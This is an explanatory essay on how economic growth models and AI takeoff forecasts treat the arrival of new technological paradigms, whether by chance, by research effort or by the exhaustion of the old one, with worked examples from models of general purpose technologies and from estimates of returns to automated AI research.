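# How growth and AI takeoff models treat the arrival of new paradigms: chance, research effort or exhaustion

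## What does it mean for a paradigm to arrive at a rate?

Technology improves when engineers refine what they already have and, occasionally, when somebody finds a different way of doing the job. Economists who model long-run growth have to assume something about how often new approaches arrive. So do forecasters who model AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Some assume that new approaches arrive by chance, with the same odds each year. Others assume the odds rise with the amount of research, or as the current approach nears its limits.

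A paradigm is a basic approach within which people make many smaller improvements until those improvements run out. Examples are steam power and deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much coal that it made sense mostly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Over the century and a half after James Watt introduced the separate condenser, his invention, higher pressures and multiple cylinders cut the coal needed for each unit of work. The gains then shrank, because the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser limit the efficiency of any design. A graph of such a technology's performance against time is called an S-curve, because it starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. The share of a paradigm's potential that engineers have already used up is called z. If the physical limit is 40 units of work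 per unit of fuel and the best engine delivers 30, z is 0.75.

Economists call a paradigm that spreads through the whole economy a general purpose technology. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) identifies electricity and information technology as probably the two most important, and dates the American electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971. Both technologies improved along an S-curve as they spread. Both eras also opened with a slowdown in productivity growth, so a new paradigm can be well under way before its benefits appear in the statistics. "Arrival" here means the moment somebody finds the paradigm, and the benefits may come much later.

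### The arrival rate

The arrival rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that somebody finds the next paradigm, given that nobody has found it yet. Statisticians also call it the hazard. The simplest assumption is that h is constant, which is known as Poisson arrival.

Suppose the rate h is 1/4 a year. The chance that nothing has turned up after t years is e^(−ht), which is 78% after one year, so the chance of an arrival within the year is 22%. Within four years it is 63%. These chances are lower than 25% and 100% because the rate applies only while the search is still on. If a thousand copies of the world were all searching, about 221 would find the paradigm in the first year. In the second year 22% of the remaining 779 would find it, which is only 172, and by the end of year four 632 would have found it. The average wait is 1/h, or four years, but half the worlds would have found it after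 2.8 years and about 8% would still be searching after ten.

Under Poisson arrival, the time already waited carries no information about the time left, so a world that has gone ten years without a new paradigm still has a 22% chance of getting one in the eleventh. If the rate changes, the same formula works with the rates added up over time. Five years at 0.1 followed by two years at 0.5 make a total of 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the chance of having found nothing is e^(−1.5), or about 22%.

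A model can leave the date of the next paradigm to chance and still let research raise the rate of arrival, just as someone who buys more lottery tickets still wins at random but wins sooner on average. Economists commonly model arrival this way, and they often write "Poisson arrival rate" for a rate that depends on research spending. Exogenous arrival is the further assumption that nothing inside the model can change the rate.

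An arrival is easiest to see in data on a small, well-recorded technology, such as the open-source chess engine Stockfish. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measures how much less computing Stockfish needed to play equally well between 2013 and 2024. The efficiency curve wobbles and drifts upward as programmers add small improvements, then jumps in 2020, when methods based on neural networks came in. Describing such a series requires a random process with a separate term for jumps, in addition to the drift and the wobble, and Poisson arrival is the simplest such term. But a single jump is a poor guide to the size of h. The probability of exactly one jump in eleven years is roughly 18% whether the rate is one in four years or one in fifty.

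### The law of idea production

For the drift, the steady run of smaller improvements, economists have a standard formula. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, put forward the original version because earlier models implied that more research should mean faster growth, and the record of the industrialised economies did not bear this out. In its present form it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

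A is the level of the technology, such as output per worker for given inputs or the efficiency of a piece of software. E is research effort, the effective amount of research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much the pace of progress rises when more people work at the same time. Researchers duplicate one another's efforts, so λ may well be below 1; at λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β determines how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each rise in A makes the next percentage gain require more research effort.

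Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, a pattern known as Moore's law, which is steady growth of about 35% a year. But Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as it had in the early 1970s. Twenty doublings raise A about a millionfold, and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16, close to that 18-fold rise, so β is roughly 0.2 (with λ set to 1). As A grows, research gets harder more slowly for chips than for the American economy as a whole, where Jones gives a β of about 3, or for corn and soybeans, where the values are around 6 or 7.

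These numbers are somewhat doubtful because estimating λ requires a measure of effort, and it is often unclear whose work to count. For chess engines, it could be the few people working on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, the hypothesis that effort makes no difference. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring effort and progress, and do not conclude that research is useless.

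The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the two exponents. If effort grows steadily, progress settles at a pace where rising difficulty cancels rising effort, and A then grows r times as fast as E. Equivalently, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ at 1, r is 5 for Moore's law and one third for the American economy.

Once the technology can do the research itself, r also determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose A is the quality of AI software, and AI systems do all the work of improving it on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A then doubles the effective number of researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, it stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls even though the effective workforce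 keeps growing.

It is uncertain which case applies to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages across the subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. But only one of the three 90% intervals lies wholly above 1, and the lowest extends down to 0.38. An average λ of 1.40 is also strange, since it implies that adding researchers in parallel raises research output more than proportionally, whereas duplicated work would have the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues also point out that software and computing power grew together in the period behind the estimates, so some of the apparent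 return to research may be a return to more computing power, which would make the true r lower.

### One rule for every case

In the law of idea production, A rises smoothly and there are no distinct paradigms. Growth economists also use a version with steps, called a "quality ladder", in which each invention multiplies productivity by a fixed factor q, so A equals q^N after N inventions. Jones shows that the same law then governs how fast the economy climbs the ladder, with E^λ × A^(−β) as the rate at which new inventions arrive. Substituting q^N for A gives E^λ × (q^β)^(−N). Research effort E therefore raises the arrival rate with exponent λ, and each past invention divides the rate by q^β. If q is 2 and β is 1, each invention halves the arrival rate for a given level of effort.

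In that version the steps come at a smooth pace. In Segerstrom's *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) they come at random, at a rate equal to a constant times research labour divided by an index of difficulty. The index grows with research whether or not the research succeeds. Li (1998), in a comment on the model also titled *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, objects that this implies that years of failure make the same project harder, when surely the project's difficulty causes the failures. Li therefore lets difficulty depend only on past successes. The objection seems right, but a long run of failures is still a good reason to believe that a project is hard, and to lower one's estimate of h, even though the project itself has not changed.

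One formula, which follows Li on this point, covers the whole range of rules:

h = m0 × (E/E0)^p × d^(−k) × x(z)

Here m0 is the base rate, which holds when research effort is at its reference level E0, nobody has found a paradigm yet and x equals 1. The effort exponent p plays the same role as λ. A tenfold rise in effort multiplies the rate by 10^p, which is 10 if p is 1, about 3.2 if p is 0.5, and 1 if p is 0. The difficulty factor d is how many times harder each paradigm is to find than the one before, and k is the number already found. The factor x is a function that rises with z, the used-up share of the current paradigm. It might go from 1 for a fresh paradigm to 10 for an exhausted one, and it falls back when a new paradigm arrives and z returns to zero.

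| Rule | Settings | If effort rises tenfold | As the current paradigm runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous arrival | p = 0, d = 1, x = 1 | No change | No change |
| Effort-dependent arrival | p above 0, x = 1 | Rate rises 10^p times | No change |
| Exhaustion-dependent arrival | x rises with z; p may be 0 | Rate rises 10^p times, and z rises sooner | Rate rises |

With exogenous settings, only m0 remains and paradigms arrive as a Poisson process. Effort-dependent rules usually have d above 1, but some modellers think knowledge makes further discovery easier, which amounts to setting d below 1 or replacing E with accumulated knowledge. In the exhaustion-dependent case, effort matters even when p is zero, because more researchers use up the current paradigm faster, so x becomes high sooner. A model can also combine these families, for example with a positive p, a d of 3 and an x that rises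 steeply near the end of a paradigm.

The formula for the economists' ladder may not apply to paradigms. A rung on the ladder is typically a better product in one industry, and industries have enough rungs for the averages to be reliable. There are too few paradigms like the steam engine and deep learning for that. The p that fits ordinary inventions need not fit the rare large ones, and d may not be constant from one paradigm to the next.

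Even so, the formula is useful for working out what each assumption implies. If effort grows a hundredfold over seventy years, at a steady 6.6% a year, with p = 0.5, d = 3 and x = 1, that growth multiplies the arrival rate by 10, while each new paradigm divides it by 3. If two paradigms arrive, the rate ends up close to where it started. In general, the rate stays near p times the growth rate of effort, divided by the natural logarithm of d. Here that is 0.03 a year, or about one paradigm every 33 years. An exogenous rate of 0.03 would produce much the same history. Segerstrom built his model to explain a similar pattern, in which patent counts stayed roughly constant over thirty years while employment in research and development rose sharply.

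When effort grows smoothly, rising difficulty has time to offset it, and the choice of rule makes little difference to how often paradigms arrive. But Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could expand the AI research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. If the expansion happened in a single year, the effort-dependent rate in the example would rise from 0.03 to 0.3 before any new paradigm had made the next one harder to find, and the exogenous rate would stay at 0.03.

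## What happens when paradigms arrive from outside the model?

The assumption that nobody can hurry the next paradigm entered growth economics fairly late, as a simplification. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of growth through creative destruction, inventions come at random, but they come sooner when more people do research. A few years later, economists modeling technologies like electricity and the computer dropped this link between research and arrival for the large technologies but kept it for the smaller inventions that follow them. They wanted to explain why productivity can stall after a major technology appears, and they could do that without explaining when it appears.

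### Research effort and ordinary inventions

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, restate the 1992 model in a simple form. An economy has *L* workers, each of whom either makes goods or does research. One researcher finds the next invention at rate *a*, so *E* researchers find it at rate *aE*. If *a* is 0.01 per year, twenty researchers average one invention every five years. Each invention multiplies productivity by a fixed factor *q* and gives its inventor a monopoly that lasts until somebody else makes the next invention. The average growth rate is the average number of inventions per year times the log of each step's size, or *aE* × ln *q*.

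Workers move into research until the expected reward from it equals the wage they could earn making goods. The expected reward is a times the value of an invention, which is:

V = profit / (ρ + aE)

Here ρ is the annual discount rate. The term aE appears alongside it because the inventor faces that annual risk of losing the market to a successor. More research therefore makes each invention worth less, which limits how many people go into research.

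Suppose each invention raises productivity by 20%, the discount rate is 5%, a is 0.01 and monopoly profits equal a quarter of the wages paid in production. An economy of 100 workers then has 19 in research and grows at 3.5% a year, while an economy of 200 has 42 in research and grows at 7.7%. Jones objected to this kind of result because larger research workforces have not brought faster growth. In the general formula for the arrival rate, the effort exponent p and the difficulty factor d are both 1 in this case, so inventions never get harder to find.

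Aghion and colleagues note that the 1992 model has only one sector, so each invention is by definition a major technological change. Read literally, the model has paradigms arriving in proportion to research. The number of researchers stays constant, so output is level between inventions and jumps up at each one. Economists had to add something to the model to get a slump after a new technology.

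### Why a new technology can lower output

The Solow paradox is the observation that computers were everywhere before they had any visible effect on productivity statistics. In *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies*, Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli (2014) attribute the literature's strong focus on the first years after a technology's introduction to this paradox.

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, proposed that a general purpose technology is of little use until people have invented enough complementary inputs, or components. Computers needed software, and electricity transformed factories after engineers replaced the central drive shaft with separate motors for the machines. Components made for the old technology do not fit the new one, so each arrival starts a new round of invention, and growth goes through a cycle with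 two phases.

Phase one begins when the new technology arrives. Firms keep producing with the old one because the components for the new one do not exist yet. But firms can now expect profits from developing those components, so workers move from production to development, and output falls. The stock market also drops sharply and recovers only towards the end of the phase, according to the account of the model in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* (Petsas, 2003).

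Phase two begins once there are enough components to make the switch worthwhile. Firms adopt the new technology and output rises, while work on further components continues. The old components are now worthless because everyone knows no firm will use them again. Growth continues until the next technology arrives and workers start leaving production again.

Helpman and Trajtenberg could not work out in general how the cycle depends on the parameters, so they simulated the model over a wide range of values. They suggested that the productivity record during electrification may support the pattern, and were more tentative about computers. A cycle that affects the whole economy at once is unrealistic, so their follow-up paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, has sectors adopt the technology one after another, using the transistor as its case. Makers of hearing aids adopted it first,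 followed by the radio and computer industries, and then by car makers and telecommunications. Each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle, and a spell of sustained growth comes only after the series of cycles.

### A timetable or a lottery

Schaefer and colleagues describe the new technology in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model as "exogenously arriving". That leaves open whether people in the model know when it will come, because an exogenous technology can arrive on a fixed timetable or at random. The Poisson arrivals in the 1992 model are random but not exogenous, since research speeds them up.

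If new technologies arrive by an exogenous Poisson process that averages one every thirty years, the expected wait for the next one is always thirty years, even after 25 years without an arrival. If they instead arrived exactly every thirty years, people would know at that point that the next one was five years away. Gaps between arrivals also vary widely under the Poisson process, with 28% shorter than ten years and 14% longer than sixty.

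Whether new technologies arrive on a timetable or by a Poisson process affects how much research people do. Suppose a component earns $1 million a year until the next technology displaces it, and the discount rate is 5%. Under the timetable, the component is worth $15.5 million if it is ready on the day its technology arrives, but only $4.4 million if it is ready when five years remain, so few people would invent one late in the cycle. Under the Poisson process, it is worth $12 million at any date because the risk of displacement is always the same, so the incentive to invent components does not fall over time.

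In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, new technologies probably arrive at predetermined dates, though the evidence is indirect. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list the assumptions that the first models of this type shared. One is that people recognise a general purpose technology as soon as it arrives and can predict its value over its entire lifetime, which they could not do exactly without knowing when its successor will come. But the list also covers Aghion and Howitt's 1998 model, where the successor's date is random and people can only calculate an expected value. The description is therefore too broad to establish whether arrival dates are predetermined in any one model.

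Schaefer and colleagues review earlier models of long-run growth in which a sequence of technologies arrives. They sort these into models with fixed intervals between technologies and models with random arrival and no long-term trend. In a 2006 model by Carlaw and Lipsey, for example, each arrival is random but the expected interval never changes. In both kinds of model, more research does not make the next technology arrive sooner.

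### A cycle with two stages

Aghion and Howitt rebuilt Helpman and Trajtenberg's cycle on their own 1992 model by adding a second stage to invention. Aghion and colleagues give the equations for this two-stage version, which assumes for simplicity that a single component is enough to put a new technology to use. *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (Aghion and Howitt, 1998) uses models of this kind to study how a major new technology spreads.

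In phase one the new technology has arrived but nobody has found the component yet. E workers do research and the other L − E make goods with the old technology. If A is the old level of productivity, output is A × F(L − E), where F is the amount a given number of workers can produce. The researchers find the component at the rate aE, as in the 1992 model. Phase two then begins, everyone goes back to production, and output is qA × F(L). During this phase the next technology arrives at a constant Poisson rate μ.

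The average length of phase one is 1/aE and that of phase two is 1/μ. Productivity rises by the factor q once per cycle, which gives:

average cycle = 1/aE + 1/μ

average growth = ln q × μaE / (μ + aE)

So research shortens phase one but does not affect μ. Suppose phase one averages ten years, phase two averages twenty, and each technology doubles productivity. More research effort then has the following effect.

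| Research effort in phase one | Average phase one | Average phase two | Average cycle | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 2.3% a year |
| Doubled | 5 years | 20 years | 25 years | 2.8% a year |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 20 years | 21 years | 3.3% a year |
| Hundredfold | 5 weeks | 20 years | 20.1 years | 3.4% a year |

Growth cannot exceed μ × ln q, here about 3.5% a year, however much research people do. If μ is zero, growth eventually stops. Aghion and colleagues link this case to Robert Gordon's 2012 prediction of a long slowdown in the developed economies as the effects of the information technology revolution fade.

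Economists have described this model's arrival rule in conflicting ways. Petsas writes that Aghion and Howitt "endogenized the arrival times" of successive technologies, which suggests that arrival depends on research effort. Aghion and colleagues write that, for simplicity, nobody directs research at the next technology, which arrives as an accidental by-product of using the last one. Arrival is better described as partly endogenous. The rate μ is fixed, but it applies only in phase two, because people must see one technology in action before anyone can think of the next. When researchers find the component sooner, the wait for the next technology also begins sooner.

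The effort exponent p measures how partial this is. A 1% rise in research effort makes the cycles about p% more frequent, where p is phase one's share of the cycle. In the example, phase one takes up a third of the cycle, so p is effectively one third. It falls to about 0.05 after a tenfold rise in effort and close to zero after a hundredfold rise.

The two stages also change the distribution of gaps between technologies. Each stage is memoryless, but the whole cycle is not, because the stages have to happen in order. If the stages average ten and twenty years, the chance that one technology follows another within five years is about 5%, compared with 15% for a single Poisson process with the same thirty-year average.

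Even this partial influence depends on the assumption that an economy uses one general purpose technology at a time. Bekar and colleagues reject this assumption because several are usually in use together. If people can discover the next technology while they are still inventing components for the last, the wait for the next one never pauses, and research has no influence on how long it lasts.

Research could also matter by making candidate technologies less likely to fail. Bekar and colleagues describe a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg in which a candidate can fail because too few supporting components follow. Suppose a candidate appears every fifteen years on average and half of them fail, so that a successful one appears every thirty years. If more component research cut the failure rate to a quarter, a successful one would appear every twenty years, even though candidates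 appeared no more often.

### What the early models explain

The two-stage model does well at what it was designed to do. Output falls when a technology arrives, because workers leave production for research. The fall is larger when more of them leave, and more research also raises average growth, so in this model economies that grow faster should have deeper slumps. Wages rise during the slump, because firms have to release workers to research. If only educated workers can do research and they are scarce enough, the new technology raises their pay relative to everyone else's. Aghion and colleagues use this to explain why wage gaps widened as information technology spread.

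The size of the slump is harder to match. If output rises with labour to the power 0.8, moving 10% of the workforce into research cuts output by about 8%, and moving 2% cuts it by 1.6%. No country employs close to 10% of its workers in research, so this shift alone can explain only a small slump. Aghion and colleagues mention other losses, such as old equipment becoming obsolete and the time people spend learning the new technology.

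The timing was also a problem, because in the simple version output drops on the day of the discovery. Aghion and Howitt therefore built a second version with three stages. First, somebody discovers the technology, which still comes from outside the model. Each sector then finds a "template", an example on which to base its own research, and finally that research yields a working application. Specialists with no other use for their skills build the templates, so this stage draws nobody out of production. The technology spreads along an S-curve, and the slowdown comes in the steep part, when many sectors are experimenting at once.

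Petsas found that if the population grows, the cycles in both Helpman and Trajtenberg's model and Aghion and Howitt's get shorter and disappear in the long run. In the two-stage model, this happens because a growing workforce supplies more researchers, which shrinks phase one towards nothing. Petsas kept the cycle from shrinking by assuming that research gets harder as the population grows. But in that model a single new technology arrives as a surprise, then spreads at a speed also set from outside the model.

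Bekar and colleagues go further and argue that the early models produced slowdowns because their authors designed them to. Carlaw and Lipsey later built a model in which research produces the new technologies and several overlap. In its simulations, arrivals have no consistent link with slowdowns, and their effects usually cancel out. Carlaw and Lipsey are two of the three reviewers, so their model is hardly an independent test, but it shows that a model can include general purpose technologies without producing slowdowns.

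### Why they left arrival outside, and what it cost

Leaving arrival outside the model made sense for this work, because a slump that follows a discovery looks much the same whether luck or effort produced the discovery. A constant μ also allows a steady state in which each cycle is, on average, like the last. If research could also speed up the next technology, workers in phase one would have to divide their time between completing the current technology and looking for its replacement, and the equations would be much harder to solve.

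The influence in the two-stage model runs in one direction only. People who develop a component take account of μ, because a new technology makes their own less valuable. The owner of the current component expects to collect v2, the value of owning it in phase two:

v2 = (profit in phase two + μ × v1) / (ρ + μ)

v1 = profit in phase one / (ρ + aE)

Here v1 is the value of still owning that component after the next technology arrives. The owner still earns money then, but wages are higher, profits are lower and a replacement may come at any time. So a higher μ lowers v2 and discourages component research. Research does not affect μ.

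This model therefore can't tell a government whether a larger research budget would bring forward the successor to the computer, because it assumes that research helps only until the current technology is in use. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* says that economic models in general offer "little insight into when the next big idea" will come, although they help to explain how firms adopt a technology once people have identified it.

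There is also a reason beyond convenience to treat arrival as exogenous. Researchers can look for a better component because they know what it is for, but they would find it hard to direct a search at something nobody has imagined. If new paradigms are accidents, a larger research budget may not produce more of them.

Aghion and colleagues say that the next technology comes from learning by doing with the last one. Even if such discoveries are accidental, this suggests that their arrival rate μ should rise with the number of people using the last technology. The equations leave μ constant, but since the workforce L is also constant, the model produces exactly the same cycles whether μ is fixed or proportional to L.

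The two versions differ when the workforce grows, because μ then rises only if it is proportional to L. For similar reasons, later economists have let the arrival rate depend on research or on accumulated knowledge.

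## How can research effort speed up the next paradigm?

In the two-stage model, research stops mattering once a technology is in use, but in later models it continues to matter. Some of these make the arrival rate depend on how many people are currently looking for a new paradigm, and others make it depend on how much people have already learned. They also differ on who pays for the search, which matters because most of the benefit of a new paradigm goes to people who did not find it.

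### Dividing researchers between this paradigm and the next

Van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg (2003), in *How to Sow and Reap as You Go*, split research into two kinds. Basic research finds the core of a possible new technology. Applied research adds "peripherals", the further inventions that make the core more productive. Both kinds of discovery arrive at random, as Poisson processes, and the two kinds of research compete for the same resources. In simplified form, the arrival rate of new cores is:

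h = a × (E − Ea)

Here E is the total number of researchers, Ea is the number doing applied research, and a is the rate at which one basic researcher finds a core. Suppose there are 100 researchers, half of them in basic research, and a is 0.001 a year. They then find a new core every 20 years on average. If a promising core arrives and 40 of the 50 basic researchers leave to work on peripherals for it, the expected wait for the next core rises to 100 years, although the total number of researchers has not changed. Those who left gradually return to basic research as the remaining peripherals become less profitable.

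A larger research budget speeds up the next paradigm only if some of the increase goes to basic research. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the arrival rate if the split between basic and applied research stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if all the added researchers do applied work.

Each core's quality is random, including how profitable it is and how much room it leaves for peripherals. A poor core draws few researchers away from basic research, so the search for the next core continues at almost the same pace. A rich core draws most of them away, so the longest waits should follow the best paradigms. Schaefer and colleagues describe the expected interval in this model as fixed, but that can be true only while the number of basic researchers stays the same. In the simulations by van Zon and colleagues, a successful arrival delays the next one.

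In this model, output grows in cycles, partly because new cores arrive and partly because applied research on the existing ones speeds up and slows down. Each new core shares the market with all its predecessors and adds less than the one before, even if it is no harder to find, so growth eventually fades towards zero.

The prospect of profit attracts researchers to both kinds of work, but it may attract too few. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) studies how the maker of a general purpose technology and the industries that apply it affect each other's incentives to innovate. A better computer chip makes it more worthwhile to write software, and better software makes it more worthwhile to improve the chip. If the two sides only trade at arm's length, neither is fully rewarded for the gains it creates for the other, and both innovate "too little, too late". Each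 side also has trouble forecasting what the other will invent, which can slow both down further.

Policy can also change what researchers look for. *General Purpose Technologies and Energy Policy* (van Zon and Kronenberg) models radical and incremental inventions that run on either carbon or non-carbon fuels. In the model, a carbon tax affects research as well as production because it changes which technologies are worth developing.

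### Ideas that anyone can copy

American companies spent a growing share of national income on research in the decades after the Second World War, but productivity growth had no clear relationship with that spending. *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm level* (Comin and Mulani, 2005) explains this by adding a second kind of invention, called a general innovation. Examples are mass production, the credit card, the programming language Fortran and the use of electricity to power a plant. Many firms can use such an idea, and its inventor can rarely patent it. General innovations need not be revolutionary, so many are smaller than a paradigm.

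Their arrival rate depends on s, the share of output that a firm currently spends on looking for them:

h = b × s^p − f

The rate is zero whenever this is negative. The constant b measures how productive the search is. The effort exponent p lies between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. The term f sets a minimum level of spending for any innovations to arrive. With b = 1, p = 0.5 and f = 0.05, spending 1% of output gives a rate of 0.05, or one general innovation every 20 years, and spending 4% gives 0.15, or one every 6.7 years. Below 0.25% of output, no general innovations arrive.

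This formula doesn't include accumulated knowledge, but the search still gets harder as the economy grows. Because s is a share of output, keeping the rate constant takes more and more spending in absolute terms.

The market leader pays for the search. A general innovation raises every firm's value by the same proportion, so the most valuable firm gains the most, and Comin and Mulani assume that searching is not worthwhile for the others. The leader does not count the gains of firms that will copy the idea. When p is 0.5, its spending is proportional to the square of the gain it expects. If the other firms together gain as much as the leader, counting their gain too would make its spending four times as large. In the example, innovations would then arrive every 6.7 years instead of every 20.

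Ordinary research reduces leaders' spending on general innovations, the broadest ideas, so a subsidy that raises total research can make such ideas arrive less often. Rivals do patentable research to displace the leader's product, and they expand it until the expected gain is no more than the cost. In the simplest case, where the firms behind the leader all sell the same product, a government subsidy of half the cost leads rivals to do more research and displace leaders sooner, until the value of being the leader has halved. The leader then cuts its spending on general innovations to a quarter of its previous level.

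Average growth is the sum of what the two kinds of invention contribute:

average growth = ho × ln qo + h × ln qg

Here ho is the arrival rate of ordinary inventions, and qo and qg are the factors by which an ordinary and a general innovation raise productivity. Suppose an ordinary invention raises productivity by 5% and a general one by 10%. If ordinary inventions come every five years and general ones every 6.7 years, productivity grows 2.4% a year. If ordinary inventions then come twice as often but general ones come only every 20 years, growth is still 2.4%. Comin and Mulani use this offset to explain the weak link between research spending and productivity growth.

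Comin and Mulani's evidence for the mechanism is indirect and comes from volatility. The National Science Foundation's figures on American research spending exclude most general innovations, so there is no direct record of firms cutting back on them. General innovations affect every industry at once, so fewer of them should make the whole economy steadier and make industries move together less. After the war the economy did become steadier, while individual firms became more volatile. The industries whose research spending rose most also saw the largest falls in their correlation with the rest of the economy. Steadier monetary policy could explain why the economy became steadier, but it would not obviously explain why the correlation fell most where research grew most. With plausible parameter values, the model reproduces about half the fall in the economy's volatility and three quarters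 of the rise in firms' volatility.

The payment problem disappears if the finder of a fundamental idea can own it. *Research and Development in the Growth Process* assumes that fundamental knowledge is useful for developing only one product line, since otherwise nobody would freely pay for the research. This assumption may suit a new drug or a new type of engine, but it suits a paradigm badly, because a paradigm is useful in many industries and its finder can usually own its uses in only a few of them.

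### Paradigms as a by-product of knowledge

In the model by Schaefer and colleagues, the next paradigm grows out of what people learn from using the current one, so nobody has to search for it. Their example is the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg based his movable type on the stamps jewellers used to mark their products, modelled his press on a wine press, and printed on paper, which already existed. If new paradigms combine existing technologies in this way, a society that knows more should find them more often.

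In this model a paradigm works by making ordinary research more productive. A firm's chance of improving its product is proportional to its research spending multiplied by B, the level the current paradigm has reached. B also sets the rate at which the next paradigm arrives:

h = 0.0045 × B

A new paradigm usually starts below the level its predecessor had reached, because firms have no experience with it. The arrival rate therefore drops after each arrival, then recovers as firms improve their products and B climbs. Growth drops for the same reason. Slumps in this model come from research becoming less productive, rather than from workers leaving production as in the two-stage model.

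At B = 1, the expected wait is 222 years. Schaefer and colleagues wanted about eleven arrivals in the two centuries up to 2008, to match a list by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar that has four general purpose technologies in the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth. That requires B to average about 12, for an expected wait of 18 years. B can rise that high because the equation limits its gain in a single year to 6 but doesn't limit its level, so the arrival rate has no ceiling and keeps rising for as long as a paradigm lasts. Schaefer and colleagues nevertheless describe 6 as the upper limit of B itself. At that level the expected wait would be 37 years, and only about five paradigms would arrive in two centuries.

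Schaefer and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times. They had chosen the parameters so that the average run would match the historical list and the growth record, so the match does not test the theory. Individual runs produced between 4 and 24 paradigms. A constant arrival rate would give a similar spread, since a thousand Poisson histories averaging eleven arrivals would typically range from about 2 to 23. Making the rate depend on knowledge changes the average history, but any one history still depends largely on luck.

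Ordinary improvements get harder as products get better, so each one takes more spending than the last, but later paradigms do not get harder to find. The constant 0.0045 never changes and B tends to rise, which has the same effect as a difficulty factor d below 1. Growth rises from near zero to 2–3% a year, with dips when new paradigms arrive.

Firms pay for the ordinary research that raises B because they want a temporary monopoly on a better product. They expect current conditions to last forever, so they in effect assume that no further paradigm will arrive. No firm therefore spends extra to bring the next paradigm closer, even though everyone's research does so. Economists would expect too little research in this situation because firms ignore part of its benefit, but Schaefer and colleagues do not calculate the shortfall.

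### Research that makes paradigms bigger

Carlaw and Lipsey's *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* models pure research, applied research and consumer goods production as one system. Several laboratories do pure research, each on its own class of technology, such as materials or power sources. Applied researchers use one technology from each class to produce practical knowledge. That knowledge improves consumer goods, and some of it also makes the laboratories more productive.

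A laboratory's yearly output of pure knowledge is:

new knowledge = K × (luck × R)^0.3

Here R is the amount of resources the laboratory uses and K reflects the applied knowledge available to it. The output accumulates in a stock that loses 2.5% of its value each year. The size of the stock when a new technology arrives determines how productive that technology can eventually become.

The model determines the arrival date separately, by drawing a random number for each laboratory every year. A new technology arrives if the number exceeds a fixed threshold, which Carlaw and Lipsey set so that each laboratory succeeds once every 35 years on average. Research does not change the probability of success, so p is 0 and d is 1 in the general formula. Carlaw and Lipsey call the technologies endogenous because they come out of research, but research mainly determines the size of the discovery.

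Research can affect the date only when a new technology is not adopted at first. If no applied researcher expects to do better with it than with the old one, it goes back to the laboratory for more work, and they reconsider it every year. More pure research raises its potential and could get it into use sooner. If pure research stopped, the lottery would still produce new technologies, but the stock of knowledge would shrink and these technologies would soon have nothing to add.

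A tenfold rise in R only doubles the yearly output of pure knowledge, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The stock of pure knowledge then takes 27 years to move halfway to its new level, ignoring any feedback through applied knowledge. Once a technology arrives, applied researchers gain half its extra potential after 100 years and 90% after about 130. Most of the benefits of a large research programme begun today would therefore come more than a century later.

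The government pays for pure research by taxing the other two sectors, and it gives the results away. That removes the problem of firms copying one another's ideas, but the government decides how much to fund with no market signal of whether the amount is too low. Growth in the simulations averages 1.9% a year and fluctuates a good deal.

### A sudden rise in researchers

The difference between current effort and accumulated knowledge is hard to see while research grows steadily. Take two rules, with S as the total of all past research effort and S0 as its starting level:

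current effort: h = m0 × (E/E0)^p

accumulated knowledge: h = m0 × (S/S0)^p

If effort has always grown by 5% a year, total past effort always equals 20 years of work at the current level. The total therefore doubles whenever effort does, and the two rules give the same arrival rate every year.

Now suppose research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. With m0 at 0.03 and p at 1, the first rule raises the arrival rate to 0.3 at once. Under the second rule, the rate depends on the stock of accumulated research, which starts at twenty years' worth at the old pace and now grows by ten such years each year. The rate is therefore 1.5 times its old level after one year and reaches ten times that level only after 18 years. The next table compares both rules with an exogenous rate that stays at 0.03.

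| | Exogenous rate | Current effort | Accumulated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate just after the rise | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a new paradigm within 1 year | 3% | 26% | 4% |
| Within 5 years | 14% | 78% | 29% |
| Within 10 years | 26% | 95% | 65% |
| Median wait | 23 years | 2.3 years | 7.8 years |

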